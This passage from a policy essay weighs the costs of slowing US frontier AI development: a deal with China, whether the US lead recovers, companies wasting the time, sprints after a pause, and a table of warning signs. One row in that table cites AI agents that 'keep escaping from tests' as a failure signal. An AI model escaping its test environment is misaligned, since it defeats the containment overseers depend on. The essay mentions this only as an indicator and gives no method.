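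China also has to agree. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) proposes that Washington be ready to threaten China with severe trade restrictions to overcome its reluctance to stay in second place. IFP recommends a more modest start, in which the two governments use their existing AI talks to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance. Companies that let auditors verify a domestic slowdown would test some of the same methods.

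### Wasting the lead or needing it again

Any lead time America uses for safety in 2027 may not be available in 2028, when the models will be more dangerous. Those models should also be more useful for safety research, so researchers might get more done in a month then. A fixed compute cap is a poor way to save time for that stage, because most of the time it gains comes at lower levels of capability. Waiting is also risky, because a government may fail to act when the time comes. The AI Futures Project's staff disagree about whether to slow down sharply now, but all would start with moderate limits to learn how such limits work.

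The lead could also partly recover. If American companies returned to full speed after the slow year in the table, a follower that borrowed 80% of its progress would again be 7.3 months behind a year later. One that borrowed half would be 6.7 months behind, and one that borrowed nothing would stay four months behind. A lead that comes from having more chips can be rebuilt while the chip advantage lasts. But it would not recover this way if China used the slow year to automate its own AI research.

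Companies could also waste the time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next six weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, though evaluators embedded in the company could.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, sees the same weakness in rules that let companies proceed once they have argued convincingly that a model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make that argument for a model capable of serious harm, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. Companies might then continue as before, but with official approval. Compute limits or waiting periods are cruder but leave less to argue about.

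A pause could also be followed by a burst of rapid development, because companies would still acquire chips, prepare data and think of better methods during a complete halt, then use them all at once when it ended. Steady limits let less of this build up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to stop and later resume in a worse position, but is more sympathetic to adjusting the speed of development.

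Chinese developers already have strong reasons to go as fast as they can, and a shortage of chips is their main constraint. They might still speed up if they saw a chance to overtake, but the greater danger may be that Beijing would give them more money and pool their compute once it believed they could take the lead.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, has the opposite worry. AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, so a pause could set off an AI winter from which development would struggle to recover. This is a reasonable objection to a complete halt. It applies less to a cap on research, under which companies would have more compute for paying customers.

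### Signs that the spending is failing

| Sign | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Chinese models improve as fast as before on held-out tests | They borrow less than expected, so slowing costs more |
| The measured lead falls below four months | The budget is gone and only the reserves are left |
| One leading American company refuses to take part | The others are losing their places without making the country safer |
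| Audits find no fall in capabilities research | The slowdown exists only on paper |
| Companies stockpile training data and idle chips | A sprint is likely when the limits end |
| Security is no better, and agents keep escaping from tests | The companies are wasting the time |
| Someone steals model weights | The lead may already have disappeared |

A government should decide before a slowdown begins how it would respond to each warning sign. If Chinese models caught up faster than expected, it could relax the limits, but new training runs take months, so it would have to act while some of the lead remained. If companies were wasting the time, relaxing the limits would reward them, so it would be better to move more of their compute to safety research and give the evaluators more power.
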